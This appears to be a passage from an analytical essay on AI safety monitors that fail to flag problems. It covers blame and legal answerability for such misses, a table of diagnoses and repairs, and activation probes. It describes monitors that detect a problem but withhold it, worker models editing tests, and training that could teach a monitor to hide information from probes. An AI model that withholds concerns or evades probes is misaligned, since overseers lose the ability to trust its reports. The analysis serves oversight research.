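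An unreported detection affects a monitor's blame if we judge the monitor by its actual credence, but not if we judge it by what it should have detected. Suppose that one monitor detects the hidden bug and has a credence of 0.9, while another detects nothing and has a credence of 0.05, and neither flags the transcript. By the first standard, their blame is 0.9 and 0.05. By the second, if a competent monitor would have had a credence of 0.9, both have a blame of 0.9, so probing their activations would make no difference to their blame.

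It is not obvious what a monitor should have detected, so investigators could give the same transcript to comparable monitors, or to an expert who does not know the outcome. If the transcript looks just like many legitimate ones, a low credence in a problem was reasonable and the monitor was not at fault for it.

When people are to blame for their ignorance, it is usually because of something they did or failed to do earlier, as when the doctor didn't read the literature or the lifeguard stayed up too late. A monitor generally makes no such choice before it receives the transcript. Its developers chose its training, and the people who deployed it chose its inputs and decided that it was good enough for the task. If it fails to detect a problem it should have detected, the earlier choice that explains its ignorance was usually made by people.

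The law also recognises wilful blindness, in which someone suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. Courts often treat this much like knowledge. The idea could apply to a monitor that has investigative tools, registers a suspicious edit, and avoids opening the file because of what it would find. Showing this would require evidence about why the monitor left the file closed, since it may have had no instruction to open it. Wilful blindness may fit the people around a monitor better. For example, a company could suspect that its monitor misses many edited tests and avoid measuring the miss rate because it does not want to know.

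A knowing failure to report a problem can be worse than an innocent failure to detect it, but is not always worse than a negligent failure to detect it. The argument for shifting blame to the monitor is therefore strongest when the monitor is compared with one that did not detect the problem and could not reasonably have done so.

### Whether a model can be blamed at all

Even if every premise holds, the monitor is morally at fault only if a model can be morally at fault. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two opposing views. One is that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and judgements about right and wrong. The other is that current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*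 (2026) takes the second view of current language models. It accepts that people can judge a model's outputs by norms, but denies that the model can appropriately be held morally responsible. In the rounding-bug case, the score of 0.2 could therefore be wrong without the monitor deserving blame.

Better probes would not settle this disagreement, because even a perfect reading of the monitor's activations would show what information it had and used but not whether it is a moral agent.

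*Asymmetric Communication* argues that a system's capacities matter less than whether people give it a position in a practice governed by norms. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which is more concerned with practical consequences, recommends ways to hold either the AI system or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable whenever the system can cause significant harm. Both approaches let people say that a monitor failed in its role without first deciding whether it has moral understanding. But a monitor cannot pay compensation or explain a company's decisions, so in practice someone else has to answer for its failures.

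People choose a monitor's model, write its prompt, decide which parts of the transcript it receives and set the threshold. Because of this control, the "responsibility gap" that many people worry about is often narrower than it first appears. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004 for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. People have less control over tendencies that arise unintentionally during training, such as leniency towards the model's own work.

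Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable for a harm, which means having to explain and justify one's conduct, from being blameworthy. They argue that the people who deploy an AI agent can be answerable even if they did nothing wrong. In the rounding-bug case, the company might justify its threshold of 0.5 by showing that a lower one would have produced too many false alarms. It might instead offer an excuse, conceding that the prompt should have covered edited tests but showing that it could not reasonably have foreseen the need. If it can do neither, it may deserve blame.

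On Baum and colleagues' account, the company that deploys the monitor is answerable for an inadequate prompt or threshold. If the monitor failed to follow adequate instructions, the company that provided it is answerable for that failure. Both companies can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues leave deployments with several interacting agents to later work, so applying their account to a worker and its monitor extends it beyond the cases they analyse.

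An unreported detection can affect which people are held accountable, even if the monitor itself cannot be blamed. If the monitor detected a problem that its prompt clearly covered but still gave a low score, scrutiny shifts from the deployer's instructions to the provider's training. If it never received the evidence, scrutiny falls on whoever prepared its input.

Blaming the monitor could shift blame to users or victims. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of the participants who passed an attention check assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the allocations that had blamed the AI system, participants moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it.

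Part of this result is arithmetic, because removing the AI system increases everyone else's share even if participants keep those shares in the same proportions. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found an additional shift towards the user or the victim in 27% of the allocations. None of the cases involved one AI system monitoring another, but a similar shift could occur after a monitor misses a problem. If people first assign 40% of the fault to the monitor and then learn that it cannot bear any, they might move some of that 40% to the engineer who trusted its verdict.

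Some legal rules would avoid this by assigning the monitor's share to a company. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI systems with employees. American law can transfer an employee's entire share of fault to the employer. They also note that the European Union will apply strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Under such a rule, a victim would not need to prove that the monitor had detected the problem.

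### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

Whether a monitor failed to detect a problem or detected it and failed to report it matters most when people choose a fix, because the wrong fix can leave the cause of the miss in place. For example, more training on reward hacks will not help a monitor whose prompt covers only data theft.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence did not reach the monitor | Restore the missing input | The monitor flags the complete transcript |
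| The monitor received the evidence but did not recognise the problem | Use a stronger monitor, or train it on similar problems | It catches more problems in new tasks without raising more false alarms |
| The monitor reported a concern below the threshold | Lower the threshold | It catches enough extra problems to justify the extra false alarms |
| The question or answer format did not cover the problem | Ask a better question or change the format | The verdict changes on similar transcripts, and clean ones still pass |
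| A reassuring claim lowered the verdict | Remove the claim, or ask the monitor to judge the actions separately | The verdict no longer depends on the claim |
| The activations contain the information, but it does not reach the output | Use a probe as a second detector | The probe catches problems in new tasks that the monitor misses |
| The monitor withheld its concern because of the consequences | Withdraw trust from the monitor | Other detectors catch what it withheld |

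Withdrawing trust from the monitor would mean no longer relying on its clean verdicts, having another model or a person review transcripts it had already cleared, and checking other systems that use the same model. A new prompt would be a poor fix here, because the monitor might respond to the new wording but still withhold concerns in other situations.

People can act without being certain why a monitor did not flag a problem. A lower threshold and a better question for the monitor are easy to test, so it makes sense to try them before harder repairs. If the possible harm is serious, however, adding a second monitor from another developer can be reasonable even when deliberate withholding is unlikely. Replacing a monitor is justified if there is reason to expect better results from another one, even without proof that the old one was at fault.

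The available repairs also depend on who controls the monitor. A company that rents a closed monitor can change its prompt, input and threshold, but usually cannot retrain it or read its activations. If the diagnosis points to the monitor's training, the company has to either persuade the provider to act or choose another monitor. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly identifies who can act on each risk from interacting AI agents. It uses words such as "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying that the agents have intentions or moral agency.

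Penalising the monitor during training whenever a probe detects a problem that the monitor's verdict does not report could make the probe unreliable. Training can reduce the penalty either by making the monitor report more problems or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects them.

### Investigating a real miss

Experiments on monitors' activations, such as those by Shiromani and Richter and by Bowkis and Africa, used labelled datasets, not misses from a real incident. Nguyen and colleagues mention that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, but only as examples of harm. According to the headline of Diario TI's article on the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring would have raised an alert 30 hours earlier. That claim concerns whether a monitor's output could have prevented harm, not what its activations contained.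 Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Diario TI establishes whether anyone has examined a monitor's activations after a real miss.

To check whether a monitor detected a problem it did not flag, investigators would need the exact input and prompt, the model version, any reasoning the model wrote, its score and the threshold for flagging. With those records and the model's weights, they could run the same text through the monitor again and recover nearly the same activations, even if nobody had saved them. For a closed monitor, they would also need help from the company that holds the weights.
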